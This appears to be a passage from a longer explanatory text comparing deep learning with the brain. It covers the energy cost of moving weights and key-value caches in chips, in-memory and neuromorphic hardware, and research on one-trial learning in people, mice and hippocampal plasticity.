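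Parallel processing alone doesn't distinguish deep learning from the brain. The brain has about 85 billion nerve cells working at the same time, and researchers in the 1980s cited the brain as a reason to build parallel machines for neural networks.

Brains and training runs differ mainly in what they process in parallel. All the brain's cells serve one person, whose experiences arrive in a single stream and in order. A training run processes thousands of unrelated passages at once and changes the parameters only after averaging over all of them. The network makes one small adjustment after a batch of, for example, 40 million tokens. A person hearing 2,000 words an hour would need about two and a half years of waking time to hear that much, and would have to keep learning throughout.

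A network could also learn from one passage at a time, but 20 trillion tokens is about 5 billion passages of 4,000 tokens each. Even at 100 passages a second, training would take about a year and a half. The network would also forget more if the passages followed the order of one person's life instead of being shuffled. A person hears only about 280 million tokens by adulthood, which leaves time to learn from them one by one.

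## The energy cost of moving data, and chips that compute in memory

The von Neumann bottleneck increases electricity use as well as running time, because every weight has to travel from memory to the arithmetic circuits. When a language model writes a reply for one user, the chip does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches.

### Why a bit costs energy to move

A wire carries a 1 or a 0 as a high or low voltage. To raise the voltage, a circuit has to fill the wire with electric charge, and the energy turns into heat as the wire charges and empties. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, give the standard formula for the energy of sending one bit:

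*E* = ½*CV*²

*V* is the voltage and *C* is the capacitance, the amount of charge the wire holds per volt. Capacitance is proportional to length, so a wire twice as long takes at least twice as much energy to use. Long wires also need extra circuits to keep the signal clean, and these circuits use energy too.

Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, assumes a capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre for wires on a chip. At 0.9 volts, sending one bit along 10 millimetres of such wire takes about 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Sending a 32-bit number the same distance takes about 26 picojoules, while multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes about 1.3. Fetching data from a separate memory chip takes even more energy, because the connections are longer and thicker and the memory chip uses energy to find and read the data.

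The electrical engineer Mark Horowitz drew attention to this imbalance in 2014. In Horowitz's figures for the chips of that time, an arithmetic operation took 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules, and fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip took 1,300 to 2,600. Google engineers published newer figures in 2021, which papers from 2026 still use. Lemieux and Overton (2026), in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, give these values:

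| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Energy per bit fetched |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 16-bit numbers | 0.21 | |
| Multiplying two 32-bit numbers | 1.31 | |
| Fetching 64 bits from a small memory on the chip | 7.5 | 0.12 |
| Fetching 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory | 350 | 5.5 |
| Fetching 64 bits from ordinary memory | 1,300 | 20 |

High-bandwidth memory, which most AI chips use, is a stack of memory chips in the same package as the processor, so the wires are short. Lee and Bruck give its energy use as 250 to 450 picojoules per access. Between Horowitz's figures and the newer ones, the energy used by a 32-bit arithmetic operation fell by about two-thirds, but an access to ordinary memory still uses 1,300 picojoules. One access therefore now uses as much energy as 1,000 operations, up from 350.

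Some writers give far larger ratios because they compare a memory access with an operation that uses less energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* puts the ratio at 64,000, but that is for a simple addition, and neural networks need multiplications too.

### One token from a 7-billion-parameter model

Li works through the case of a model with 7 billion parameters. Each parameter takes up two bytes, so the model occupies 14 gigabytes. That is far more than a processor can hold in its own on-chip memory, which amounts to about 50 megabytes in the main cache of Nvidia's H100. To produce one token, the chip therefore has to read all the weights from outside. At 20 picojoules a bit, this takes

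14 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits × 20 × 10⁻¹² joules = 2.24 joules.

The arithmetic requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 14 billion operations. At 1.31 picojoules each, they take about 0.02 joules, less than a hundredth as much.

Most of the reading is avoidable when many people use the model at once, because the chip can fetch the weights once for the whole batch, as it does in training. If *B* requests share the reading, each token costs

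2.24/*B* + 0.02 joules.

That comes to 2.26 joules per token for a single request, 0.24 for ten and 0.04 for 120. At about 120 requests, reading and arithmetic use the same amount of energy, so adding more requests can at most halve the energy per token.

The figure of 20 picojoules a bit is too high for some kinds of memory. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give rough power and speed figures that imply about 3 picojoules a bit for the newest high-bandwidth memory, 7 for the memory in phones and 29 for ordinary server memory. The figure of 1.31 picojoules is also too high, because it is for 32-bit arithmetic and language models usually run with 16 bits or fewer. With the newest memory and 16-bit arithmetic, reading the weights takes 0.34 joules and the arithmetic takes about 0.002. The two corrections nearly cancel,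 which puts the break-even point at about 150 requests.

These sums also leave out the power used by the rest of the machine. According to *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), an H100 running at full power and reading memory at top speed uses 26 picojoules per bit, including the power drawn by the processor and everything else on the board. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) models a chip package in which memory accounts for at most a third of the power during text generation. The processor uses most of the rest, though its share is an upper bound because the model assumes full power even when much of the processor is idle. Slow memory therefore also wastes energy by keeping a large processor switched on while it waits for data.

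### Arithmetic intensity

**Arithmetic intensity** is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it fetches from memory. For a model with *N* parameters of two bytes each and a batch of *B* requests, it is

2*NB* operations / 2*N* bytes = *B* operations per byte.

A single request has an intensity of 1, and a batch of 120 has an intensity of 120. The intensity needed to keep the arithmetic circuits busy depends on the chip. An H100 sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and its memory delivers at most 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it can do about 120 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. This matches the break-even point for energy only by coincidence. With one request, the chip takes 4.2 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.035 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

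Memory has fallen further behind arithmetic: Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory speed rose only 17-fold. Using fewer bits per number reduces the work of both reading and arithmetic. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the data to be read to about a quarter, and Lemieux and Overton explain that a multiplier's circuits shrink roughly with the square of the number of digits they handle. But since the arithmetic also becomes easier, reading remains the larger burden for a single user.

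Arithmetic intensity is much higher in training, and when a model reads a prompt, because each weight is applied to thousands of tokens together. Fetching weights then takes only a small share of the energy. Training still has to move other data, including the slopes (gradients) that chips exchange and the outputs of every layer, which the backward pass needs. The argument's third claim, that deep learning uses so much energy mainly because data must move, therefore fits running a finished model better than it fits training.

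### What batching does not save

Attention makes each new token depend on the ones before it. To avoid recomputing everything, the chip stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token in every layer. It reads this store, called the **key-value cache**, each time it produces another token. All requests share the same weights, but each has its own cache, so the chip must read 120 separate caches to serve 120 requests.

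In Li's example, the cache takes 16 kilobytes per token in each of 32 layers, or about half a megabyte per token. The cache for a 4,000-token conversation takes up 2.1 gigabytes, and reading it once uses 0.34 joules at 20 picojoules a bit. In a batch of 120, each request's share of the energy for reading the weights is 0.02 joules. But 120 such conversations would need about 250 gigabytes for their caches, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Newer models compress the cache or let several parts of a layer share it, but people also give them longer texts, which make it larger.

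*Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (2026) measured this energy use on three generations of Nvidia chips, using the attention design of OPT-175B, a 2022 Meta model with 175 billion parameters. Reading the cache took about 5.8 microjoules per earlier token per layer on all three chips, varying by less than 2 per cent. After 32,000 tokens of context, reading the cache across the model's 96 layers therefore takes about 18 joules for each further token. The newest chip reads its memory four times as fast as the oldest but uses no less energy to read the same cache.

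Estimates of a real service's energy use vary widely for the same reason. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* estimated the energy used in a set of programming sessions in which AI agents repeatedly reread long histories. The total was 105 kilowatt-hours under one set of assumptions about cache reading, and 33 kilowatt-hours when the researchers assumed the H100's 26 picojoules per bit.

### Where the brain spends its energy

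A synapse stores a connection strength and applies it to each signal that arrives, so the strength never has to be moved. Lee and Bruck conclude that the brain uses most of its energy for computation, while a computer uses most of its energy to move data. However, they calculate their figure for the brain by dividing its 20 watts by an estimated 10¹⁸ operations a second. This gives the average energy per operation and can't show how much of that energy is used for communication.

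In *Communication Consumes 35 Times More Energy than Computation in the Human Cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) used published data on brain cells to estimate how much energy the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses for computation and communication. They attributed about 0.1 watts to computation, meaning the way a cell combines its incoming signals, and about 3.5 watts to communication, meaning the electrical pulses that travel along nerve fibres and the chemicals that synapses release. The ratio would be lower if the release of chemicals were counted as computation. Even so, the estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that brains are efficient because they hardly move any data.

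Brains save energy on communication in a different way, by keeping connection strengths in place and sending only short pulses. These pulses are also infrequent. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) reports that the average nerve cell receives about 4,200 signals a second and sends one pulse every 1.4 seconds.

Olin-Ammentorp uses this firing rate and the number of synapses to estimate that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, or 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules per operation. A chip uses about 0.3 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and addition together. The comparison is crude, because a synapse does more than multiply, and Lee and Bruck's figure of 10¹⁸ operations a second is more than a thousand times higher than the rate behind Olin-Ammentorp's estimate. But if the estimate is roughly right, chips already do arithmetic with almost as little energy as brains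 do. Their larger disadvantage is the energy needed to move the weights to where the arithmetic is done.

Olin-Ammentorp also compares energy per word. A person who talks at 200 words a minute with a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules a word. Twelve language models running on H100 and B200 chips used less, but only because they served many requests together. With a single user, the 7-billion-parameter model would be close to the brain's figure, because an H100 at its full 700 watts can produce at most 240 tokens a second, which works out at about 4 joules a word. The brain's 6 joules also cover seeing, breathing and keeping upright, and a person knows things that a model of this size doesn't.

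Very little of the brain's energy goes to any particular task. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) reports an analysis that found a brain doing active tasks used only 5 per cent more energy than a resting one. By that measure, talking uses an extra 0.3 joules a word. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) suggests that brains use so much energy at rest because background activity does useful work, which reduces the energy they need during active periods.

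### Eighteen years of a brain and one training run

A brain that runs on 20 watts for 18 years uses

20 watts × 24 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 3,150 kilowatt-hours.

Training a large model takes far more energy. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, needed over a million kilowatt-hours, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. Developers seldom publish such figures for their leading models, but Meta did report that its largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, took 30.84 million hours of H100 time to train. The 54 days described earlier account for about two thirds of that. At 700 watts per chip, the full training time comes to 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling or the rest of the computers. The same energy would power about 6,800 brains from birth to the age of 18.

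Many people can share one trained model, though, while each person has to learn separately. If 100 million people used the Llama model, its training would come to 0.22 kilowatt-hours per person, as much as a brain uses in 11 hours. Each query would use additional energy. Vahdatpour and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Software–Hardware Co-Design for Machine Learning*, cite work in which running language models causes more than half of their lifetime emissions. The brain's 3,150 kilowatt-hours cover both learning and use.

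The comparison also depends on how much of the human body's energy use is counted. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body's 100 watts, since people learn by moving around and handling things, and finds that 25 years of human life take about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. None of these figures includes the energy used over the course of evolution.

Training Meta's Llama model took less energy per token of language than a person's brain uses. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so each token took about 5 joules. An 18-year-old who has encountered 280 million tokens has used about 40 joules of brain energy for each. This doesn't show that the model is the more efficient learner, because the person also used that energy for much else and the brain has far more synapses than the model has parameters. The training run used so much energy because the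 model read more than 50,000 times as many tokens as the person encountered.

### Computing inside the memory

**In-memory computing** does the arithmetic where the weights are stored, so they don't have to be moved. In the analogue version, a chip stores each weight as the conductance (how easily current flows) of a memory cell. The cells form a grid, and the inputs enter along the rows as voltages. Each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage. The currents in a column add up by themselves because they flow into the same wire.

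For example, the first unit in the layer described earlier had weights of 1, 2 and 0 and inputs of 3, 1 and 2. Its three cells would pass currents of 3, 2 and 0, and the wire would carry their total, 5, which is the unit's weighted sum. A large grid does this for thousands of units at once. For negative weights, designers use pairs of cells and subtract one current from the other.

The digital version puts small, ordinary processors into the memory chip beside the data. UPMEM, which sells such chips, reported in 2019 that a typical operation took 170 picojoules instead of 3,010. Lee and Bruck compare this with a 2023 evaluation of the real hardware, in which some database tasks used 11 to 20 per cent less energy than on a conventional machine and others used 58 per cent more.

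Most of the large gains in recent papers also come from modelling. In *Optimizing and Exploring System Performance in Compact Processing-in-Memory-based Chips*, Chen and Yang (2025) simulated an image-recognition chip with 157 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia RTX 4090, a GPU for gaming computers. Vahdatpour and Zhang describe HASTILY, an in-memory design for transformers, as 16 to 36 times more efficient than an Nvidia A40. Li proposes building the weights permanently into a chip's wiring. In Li's model, this makes the chip 50 times more efficient but the whole system only 10 to 15 times more efficient, because an ordinary processor still has to handle the key-value cache. Li measured a smaller gain in a prototype built on a reprogrammable chip, where general multipliers needed 1.81 times as many logic blocks as multipliers with fixed weights.

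Size is a serious obstacle for all of these designs. Chen and Yang calculated that an image network with 58 million parameters would need 293 square millimetres of a dense type of memory cell. At the same density, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 35,000 square millimetres, more than 40 times the area of an H100, although newer manufacturing would reduce that area. When a network doesn't fit, the chip has to keep loading new weights, which the design was supposed to avoid. In Chen and Yang's simulation, a chip too small for its network moved up to 265 times as much data as one that could hold all the weights.

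Chips that keep all their weights in fast on-chip memory have the same problem. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, note that Cerebras and Groq both tried to do without external memory but later had to add it because language models outgrew their chips. They doubt that processors inside memory chips will suit language models in data centres. Each processor can work only on its own bank of 32 to 64 megabytes, so even a 14-gigabyte model would have to be split into hundreds of pieces that communicate. They prefer stacking a separate processor directly under the memory, which they estimate cuts the power for moving data by a factor of two to three. They are more open to computing inside memory on phones, where models are smaller and batching can't help because there is only one user.

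### Neuromorphic chips

**Neuromorphic** chips copy more of the brain's organisation. Each artificial nerve cell has its own memory nearby, adds up the signals it receives and sends a brief pulse, or spike, only when the total passes a threshold. A cell that receives no signals does almost no work, whereas a GPU usually performs the same multiplications for a unit whose output is zero as for any other.

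According to Li, two neuromorphic chips, IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, use roughly 0.1 to 1 picojoule per operation. That is no less than 16-bit arithmetic uses on an ordinary chip, so any energy saving has to come from moving data shorter distances and from neurons that don't fire. Li considers spiking networks unsuitable for transformers, whose layers perform many large matrix multiplications in which nearly every unit is active.

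Redesigning the language model can reduce part of this problem. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a model with 370 million parameters that avoids most matrix multiplication. In preliminary results on the Intel chip, it ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small GPU, with half the energy. This is a real gain, but it falls far short of the brain's reputed efficiency, and leading models are thousands of times larger.

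### Precision and training

Analogue computing is imprecise because memory cells differ slightly from one another, their conductance drifts, and each layer adds noise to the signal from the previous one. A trained network can often tolerate this, just as it tolerates 4-bit weights. The brain also appears to work with little precision. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse, which allows about 26 different strengths.

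Training is more demanding because gradient descent makes very small changes to the weights. A cell that can hold only 26 values can't record a training step that should change a weight by a thousandth of its range. Engineers can keep a more precise copy of the weights in ordinary memory and update that instead, but then they have to move weights between that memory and the cells again.

*Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Jaiswal, Datta and Makin, 2025) describes a further problem caused by backpropagation. The backward pass needs the output of every layer from the forward pass, so the chip has to store those outputs in digital form. Converting currents to digital numbers takes most of the power and area in such analogue designs. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* models a similar problem in a design that uses light instead of electric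 current, where converters and signal amplifiers use 67 per cent of the energy.

Jaiswal and colleagues avoid backpropagation by using Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward method, in which each layer has its own loss and no error signal travels back through the network. They also restrict each unit's output to 0 or 1, so a layer can add the relevant weights without multiplying. They estimate that training this way on special hardware would use about a tenth of the energy of standard training. However, they ran the method in software on ordinary GPUs and tested it only on small image collections, and they acknowledge that forward-forward is less effective than backpropagation.

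### Cheaper energy, same number of examples

A network trained on a more efficient chip needs as many examples as before if the chip calculates the same slopes, and it may need more if the chip adds noise. With hardware ten times more efficient, Meta would have used about 2 million kilowatt-hours instead of 21.6 million, but it would still have trained its model on 15 trillion tokens.

Cheap energy could reduce the need for data indirectly, by making ensembles and similar methods more affordable.

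In-memory chips might matter more for research on other ways of learning. A conventional chip that updated a 7-billion-parameter model after every token would have to read all the weights and write them back, using about 4.5 joules per token before doing any arithmetic. If the weights stayed in place and the memory cells could hold small changes, learning from one experience at a time would no longer require this extra energy. Researchers would still need a learning rule that gets more out of each experience than gradient descent does.

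## What people and animals learn from a single trial

Brains are the obvious place to look for such a rule, because people and animals sometimes learn a great deal from one experience. How often this happens depends on what they are learning. Someone who sees a car crash may remember it for life, but learning the violin takes many lessons. A change in memory or behaviour counts as single-trial learning only if it follows from one experience and lasts.

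### Events, dangers, words and skills

Memory for events is the clearest case of single-trial learning, since each event happens only once. People can usually say the next day whom they met for lunch and what they talked about, and they can do this without generalising to other lunches. A computer can also record an event in one go, by saving a video, but a brain has the harder job of storing each event in synapses that also hold other memories, and of finding it again from a partial reminder such as a smell.

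Animals learn about some dangers in one trial too. A rat that falls ill after drinking something with a new flavour will avoid that flavour, even if the illness starts hours later. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water together with flashing lights and clicks. Rats that then became ill avoided the flavour, whereas rats that got electric shocks avoided the lights and clicks. Rats therefore learn some links more readily than others, and they seem to have an inborn tendency to connect illness with food. They also come to fear a signal after a single pairing with a shock. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that specialised brain circuits handle this kind of learning.

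The psychologists Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett reported the classic experiment on word learning in 1978. A teacher asked three- and four-year-olds to fetch "the chromium tray, not the blue one", when the only other tray was olive green. About a week later, many of the children still knew something about the new word, though often only that it named a colour. This quick first guess became known as **fast mapping**, and Carey distinguished it from the much slower process of working out exactly what a word means. The contrast with "blue" also helped the children by showing them what sort of word "chromium" was. Toddlers can need thousands of exposures to a word before they say it, as Frank's example of "book" showed.

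Motor skills mostly take practice. Typing and playing an instrument improve over thousands of repetitions. A child learning to balance on a bicycle, an example Rosenberg and colleagues mention, can go from hopeless to competent within seconds, but this success usually follows several failures, and the child has already spent years learning to stand, walk and run.

### Letters flashed for a thirtieth of a second

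People can recognise a new shape after one look, within limits. Han, Roig and colleagues (2020) measured those limits in *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*. They showed people with no experience of Korean writing one Korean letter for 33 milliseconds, then a second for the same length of time, and asked whether the two were the same. Guessing would produce correct answers 50 per cent of the time on average.

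Changing the letter's size made no significant difference. Ten participants averaged more than 85 per cent when the second letter was four times larger or smaller than the first, and more than 83 per cent when the change was tenfold. Three Korean readers scored above 92 per cent.

Changing the letter's position did matter. When people saw the first letter in the centre of their vision and the second off to one side, accuracy depended on the letters' size. For letters half a degree across, about as wide as the full moon looks, a shift of one degree lowered accuracy sharply. For letters two degrees across, accuracy stayed high for shifts of up to seven degrees.

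Han and colleagues then trained an ordinary image network on handwritten digits in many sizes and positions. The network could recognise digits at all these sizes, but this ability transferred only partly to Korean letters, and the network did worse than people when the size changed. A second network, which processed every image at several scales at once, came closer to the human results. Its accuracy also fell towards the edge of the visual field, as people's did.

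The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one Tomaso Poggio, one of the researchers, drew in an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences: "Humans can learn from very few examples, unlike deep networks." The participants had spent decades seeing objects look larger or smaller as their distance changed, while the network had seen only digits. Han and colleagues say that the human ability could be inborn or could develop with experience. The second letter appeared only about a second after the first, so the experiment tested recognition after one exposure and didn't show that anyone had learned the letter permanently.

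### New objects and a simple learning rule

Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, followed the whole course of learning as 70 people learned to tell apart pairs of invented three-dimensional objects. There were 64 pairs, with 100 trials for each. On each trial, a picture of one object from the pair appeared for a fifth of a second, the participant pressed one of two keys, and the computer showed whether the answer was right. No picture appeared twice, and the objects' size, position, angle and background varied across trials.

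People could only guess on the first trial. On the second they were right 65 per cent of the time, so a single example had already helped. They reached 75 per cent after about four examples and 87 per cent by the hundredth trial. Some pairs remained difficult throughout, and people averaged only about 65 per cent on the hardest tenth.

Lee and DiCarlo compared people with 2,408 simple models. Each model took its description of a picture, a list of numbers called **features**, from a layer of a network already trained on ImageNet. The network itself stayed fixed. Only one further layer learned, by the rule

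**w** ← **w** + β**x**

where **x** is the list of features, **w** is the list of weights for one of the keys, and β depends on whether the answer was right. The model presses the key with the larger weighted sum.

Suppose all the weights start at zero, a picture of the first object has the features (1, 0, 1), and the model happens to press the correct key. If β is 0.5, the weights for that key become (0.5, 0, 0.5). Another view of the same object, with features (1, 1, 1), then gives that key a sum of 1, while a view of the second object, with features (0, 1, 0), gives it 0. The model has learned something useful from one trial because it represents different views of the same object with similar features.

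The best models matched or exceeded people's average accuracy over all 100 trials, and the pairs that were difficult for people were mostly difficult for the models too. The choice of features explained 99.8 per cent of the variation in how closely the models matched people, while the choice among seven versions of the learning rule explained less than 0.1 per cent. All seven versions are forms of gradient descent on a single layer, so improvement after one trial is not by itself evidence of a different learning procedure.

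Over the first five trials, every model was less accurate than people. Five participants also beat the best model over the full 100 trials, averaging 92 per cent to its 88. In a separate test, people practised for ten trials with one picture of each object and then saw altered versions. They coped almost perfectly with changes of position, background and contrast. The best models did worse than people when the researchers changed an object's size, blurred the picture, added noise or deleted parts of the object.

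Better features might close this gap, or people might have a faster learning rule. Lee and DiCarlo's results can't distinguish these explanations, partly because the models' features were fixed. But visual cortex changes when monkeys learn new objects, and Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) have since modelled those changes in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*.

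### Mice in a labyrinth

Rosenberg and colleagues let 20 mice, one at a time, explore a dark maze for a night without training or handling. From the entrance, the corridor forked six times before reaching one of 64 dead ends. Ten of the mice were thirsty, and one dead end had a port that gave them a drop of water at most once every 90 seconds.

All ten mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. After that, their wrong turns on the way from the entrance fell by nearly two thirds over about ten drinks, and late in the night about three quarters of the trips were perfect. A perfect trip takes six correct choices, each among three options including turning back, so a mouse choosing at random would make one in 3⁶ = 729 attempts on average.

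The mice might have been following their own scent, so the researchers rotated the maze 180 degrees after four of the mice had learned the route. Three of them still went to the real port before going where a scent trail would have led, and the fourth did so after one mistake.

Mice learned the way out even faster. On their first trip deep into the maze, nearly all of them returned from a dead end to the exit without a wrong turn, usually by a different route from the one they had taken in. Rosenberg and colleagues call this one-shot learning. The evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because they counted only the last stretch in which the mouse didn't turn back, and because mice tend to take side branches, which often lead outwards in this maze. Even so, a mouse would be unlikely to make six correct choices in a row by luck.

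Rosenberg and colleagues compare such feats by measuring each task's complexity in bits. A choice between two equally likely actions counts as one bit, and the route to the water comes to 6 × log₂3, or about 9.5 bits.

| What the animal learns | Experience needed | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| A female mouse learns her mate's smell | One mating | At most 1 bit |
| A rat or mouse learns that a signal means a shock | One shock | At most 1 bit |
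| A bee learns that a smell means sugar | One pairing | At most 1 bit |
| A mouse learns the route to water | About 10 rewards | About 10 bits |
| A mouse learns which way to turn a wheel when a light appears | About 10,000 trials | 1 bit |

Mice take three to six weeks to learn to turn a wheel in response to a light, and even then their accuracy gets only two thirds of the way from guessing to perfect. A mouse can therefore need one experience or thousands to learn a task, and the slow task here is simpler than the maze. Unlike the wheel task, finding a way through tunnels is something mice do in the wild.

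Counting only the ten rewards also makes the mouse look more efficient than it is, because it has many more than ten experiences. A mouse in the labyrinth makes about 2,000 turning decisions an hour, so it may have made hundreds before its tenth drink. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (2026), Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues modelled mice in another maze and concluded that much of the learning happens before the first reward, as the animal builds a model of its surroundings.

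### How one event can create a place cell

Much of the search for a mechanism has focused on the **hippocampus**, a brain region important for remembering events and places. It contains **place cells**, which each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. A place cell can start firing at a new spot after the animal passes through it just once.

Donald Hebb's theory has been the main account of learning at synapses for decades. In its usual modern form, a synapse grows stronger when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, within a few hundredths of a second. Each pairing has a small effect, so learning takes many pairings. That suits gradual learning, but not learning from a single event that lasts several seconds, such as a mouse crossing a room once.

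Jeffrey Magee's laboratory found another kind of change while recording from the hippocampus of running mice, and in 2017 named it **behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity**, or BTSP. Madar, Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*, review the evidence for how it works. In outline, the steps are these:

1. As the mouse runs, cells in an area called CA3 fire at different points along the track. They send signals to a cell in the neighbouring area CA1 that has so far been silent.
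2. Each signal leaves a temporary trace at its synapse. The trace fades over several seconds and doesn't change the synapse by itself.
3. Input from CA3 coincides with input from the entorhinal cortex, a region that connects the hippocampus with the rest of the cortex. Together they set off a **plateau potential**, a long surge of voltage in the branches of the CA1 cell.
4. The plateau sends a signal through much of the cell. Where this signal meets a trace, the synapse can change strength in one large step.
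5. On the next lap, the strengthened synapses make the cell fire near the same spot, so it has become a place cell.

The signal from the plateau also takes time to fade, so synapses that become active shortly afterwards can change too. According to Wu and Maass (2025), in *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)*, weak synapses grow stronger if they are active between three seconds before the start of the plateau and two seconds after it. Strong synapses weaken if they are active somewhat earlier or later, which allows a cell to stop responding to an old place when it starts responding to a new one.

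A mouse running at 10 centimetres a second covers 50 centimetres in that five-second window, and at 20 centimetres a second it covers a metre. A plateau during a faster run should therefore produce a place cell that responds over a longer stretch of track, and Magee's laboratory confirmed this.

In models fitted to the recordings, the largest change from BTSP is 8 to 16 times the largest from ordinary Hebbian pairing. Gradient descent differs from BTSP even more, because it makes a small change to nearly every parameter for each batch of examples. A CA1 cell has a plateau only about once every 2,000 seconds. With a ten-second window around each plateau, about one cell in 200 is within its window at any given moment. An experience can therefore have a large effect on a few cells without affecting most others or the memories that depend on them.

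### Storing thousands of patterns in one showing each

Wu and Maass built a computer model to find out what sort of memory such a rule would produce. It has 25,000 input cells and 39,000 memory cells, about a tenth of the numbers in a rat's CA3 and CA1. Every synapse has a strength of 0 or 1. The model receives each item once, as a pattern of about 125 active inputs.

For each item, a random 0.5 per cent of the memory cells, about 195, are within a plateau's window. The rule applies with a probability of one half, which represents the uncertain timing of input and plateau. When it applies, only synapses from the active inputs change, switching from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

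When the same pattern appears later, the cells that had a plateau for it receive much more input than they do for other patterns. Wu and Maass set the firing threshold between these two levels. If part of the pattern is missing, the cells' total input usually still exceeds the threshold, and recall remained good with up to a third of the active inputs removed. The model did about as well as a Hopfield network, a standard model of associative memory whose synapses can have many different strengths. Two-valued synapses would also suit the in-memory chips described earlier, on which small changes are hard to record.

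This is a model of remembering, and it doesn't learn a grammar or discover what dogs have in common. Other researchers have tried to adapt BTSP for such tasks. Madar and colleagues describe a layered network by Galloni and colleagues that used plateaus as error signals. It classified handwritten digits about as well as a network trained by backpropagation, but needed thousands of training steps. Cone, Clopath and Costa propose a more general form of the rule in *Credit Assignment via Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*. BTSP's long time window makes it hard to tell which of several events within a few seconds was the important one.

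### A fast store and a slow one

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why a brain might need two kinds of learning. In their theory of **complementary learning systems**, the hippocampus stores each experience quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap little. The neocortex, which makes up most of the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, so what it learns about one bird also applies to others.

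In one experiment, a small neural network first learned facts about plants and animals. Training it next only on facts about penguins, which are birds but can't fly, taught it those facts quickly but damaged its knowledge of other animals. When the penguin facts were mixed with the old ones, the network learned them more slowly and kept what it already knew. The loss of old knowledge in the first case is called catastrophic forgetting.

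In their theory, the hippocampus solves this by replaying recent experiences to the neocortex, during sleep and at other times, mixed with older material. The earlier two-parameter network had to train on facts A and B alternately, about ten times each. An animal with a fast store could experience B once, save it, and replay it ten times. An observer would see one trial, but the slow system would have made ten small updates.

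Evidence for separate systems came partly from Henry Molaison, who lost much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain in a 1953 operation. Afterwards he could remember a good deal from his earlier life but almost nothing that happened after the operation. Yet over three days of practice, he got better at tracing a star seen in a mirror, even though he didn't remember practicing. Slow learning of a skill could therefore continue without the system that stores events.

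BTSP fits the role of the fast system well. Madar and colleagues point out that Hebbian changes build up gradually, whereas BTSP's effects soon reach a ceiling, which makes it poorly suited to finding regularities over many repetitions. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which slow learning from errors builds useful descriptions of the world and BTSP quickly learns how to act on them. Lee and DiCarlo's models similarly combined features learned over long training with one layer that learned fast.

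The neocortex doesn't always learn slowly, however. In an experiment that Dorothy Tse and colleagues published in 2007, rats learned to match six flavours of food with six places in an arena. Each rat tasted one flavour at the start and could then dig for more of it in the matching place. The rats took weeks to learn the six pairs. The researchers then replaced two of the pairs with new ones and gave the rats a single trial on each. A day later, the rats remembered both new pairs.

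Two days after that trial, Tse and colleagues removed the hippocampus from some of the rats. These rats still remembered the new pairs but couldn't learn further ones. The memory therefore no longer depended on the hippocampus, a change that researchers had expected to take weeks. The fast learning also depended on a stable framework, because rats whose flavours and places kept changing never mastered the task.

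McClelland returned to the 1995 network in 2013 and found that it too could learn new facts quickly, with little damage to old ones, if the new facts fitted what it had already learned. Learning about the penguin had damaged old facts because the penguin didn't fit the pattern the network had learned. Tse's rats learned in one trial, but only after weeks of training in the same arena.

### Does this mechanism explain one-trial learning?

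Nobody has yet shown that BTSP causes an animal to remember something after one experience. Madar and colleagues say that researchers lack good ways to switch plateaus on and off directly, so the evidence is mostly indirect. For example, plateaus seem to be more common in new surroundings, where there is more to learn. Researchers also haven't followed the synaptic changes beyond their early phase, and a memory of an event has to last much longer than that.

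Reports also differ on how reliably a single plateau works. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) reports that cells fired in the chosen location 99.5 per cent of the time after researchers triggered a plateau. Madar and colleagues note that experimenters generally repeat the stimulation five times, so it is unclear how often a single attempt produces a plateau. They also conclude that some place cells form without BTSP.

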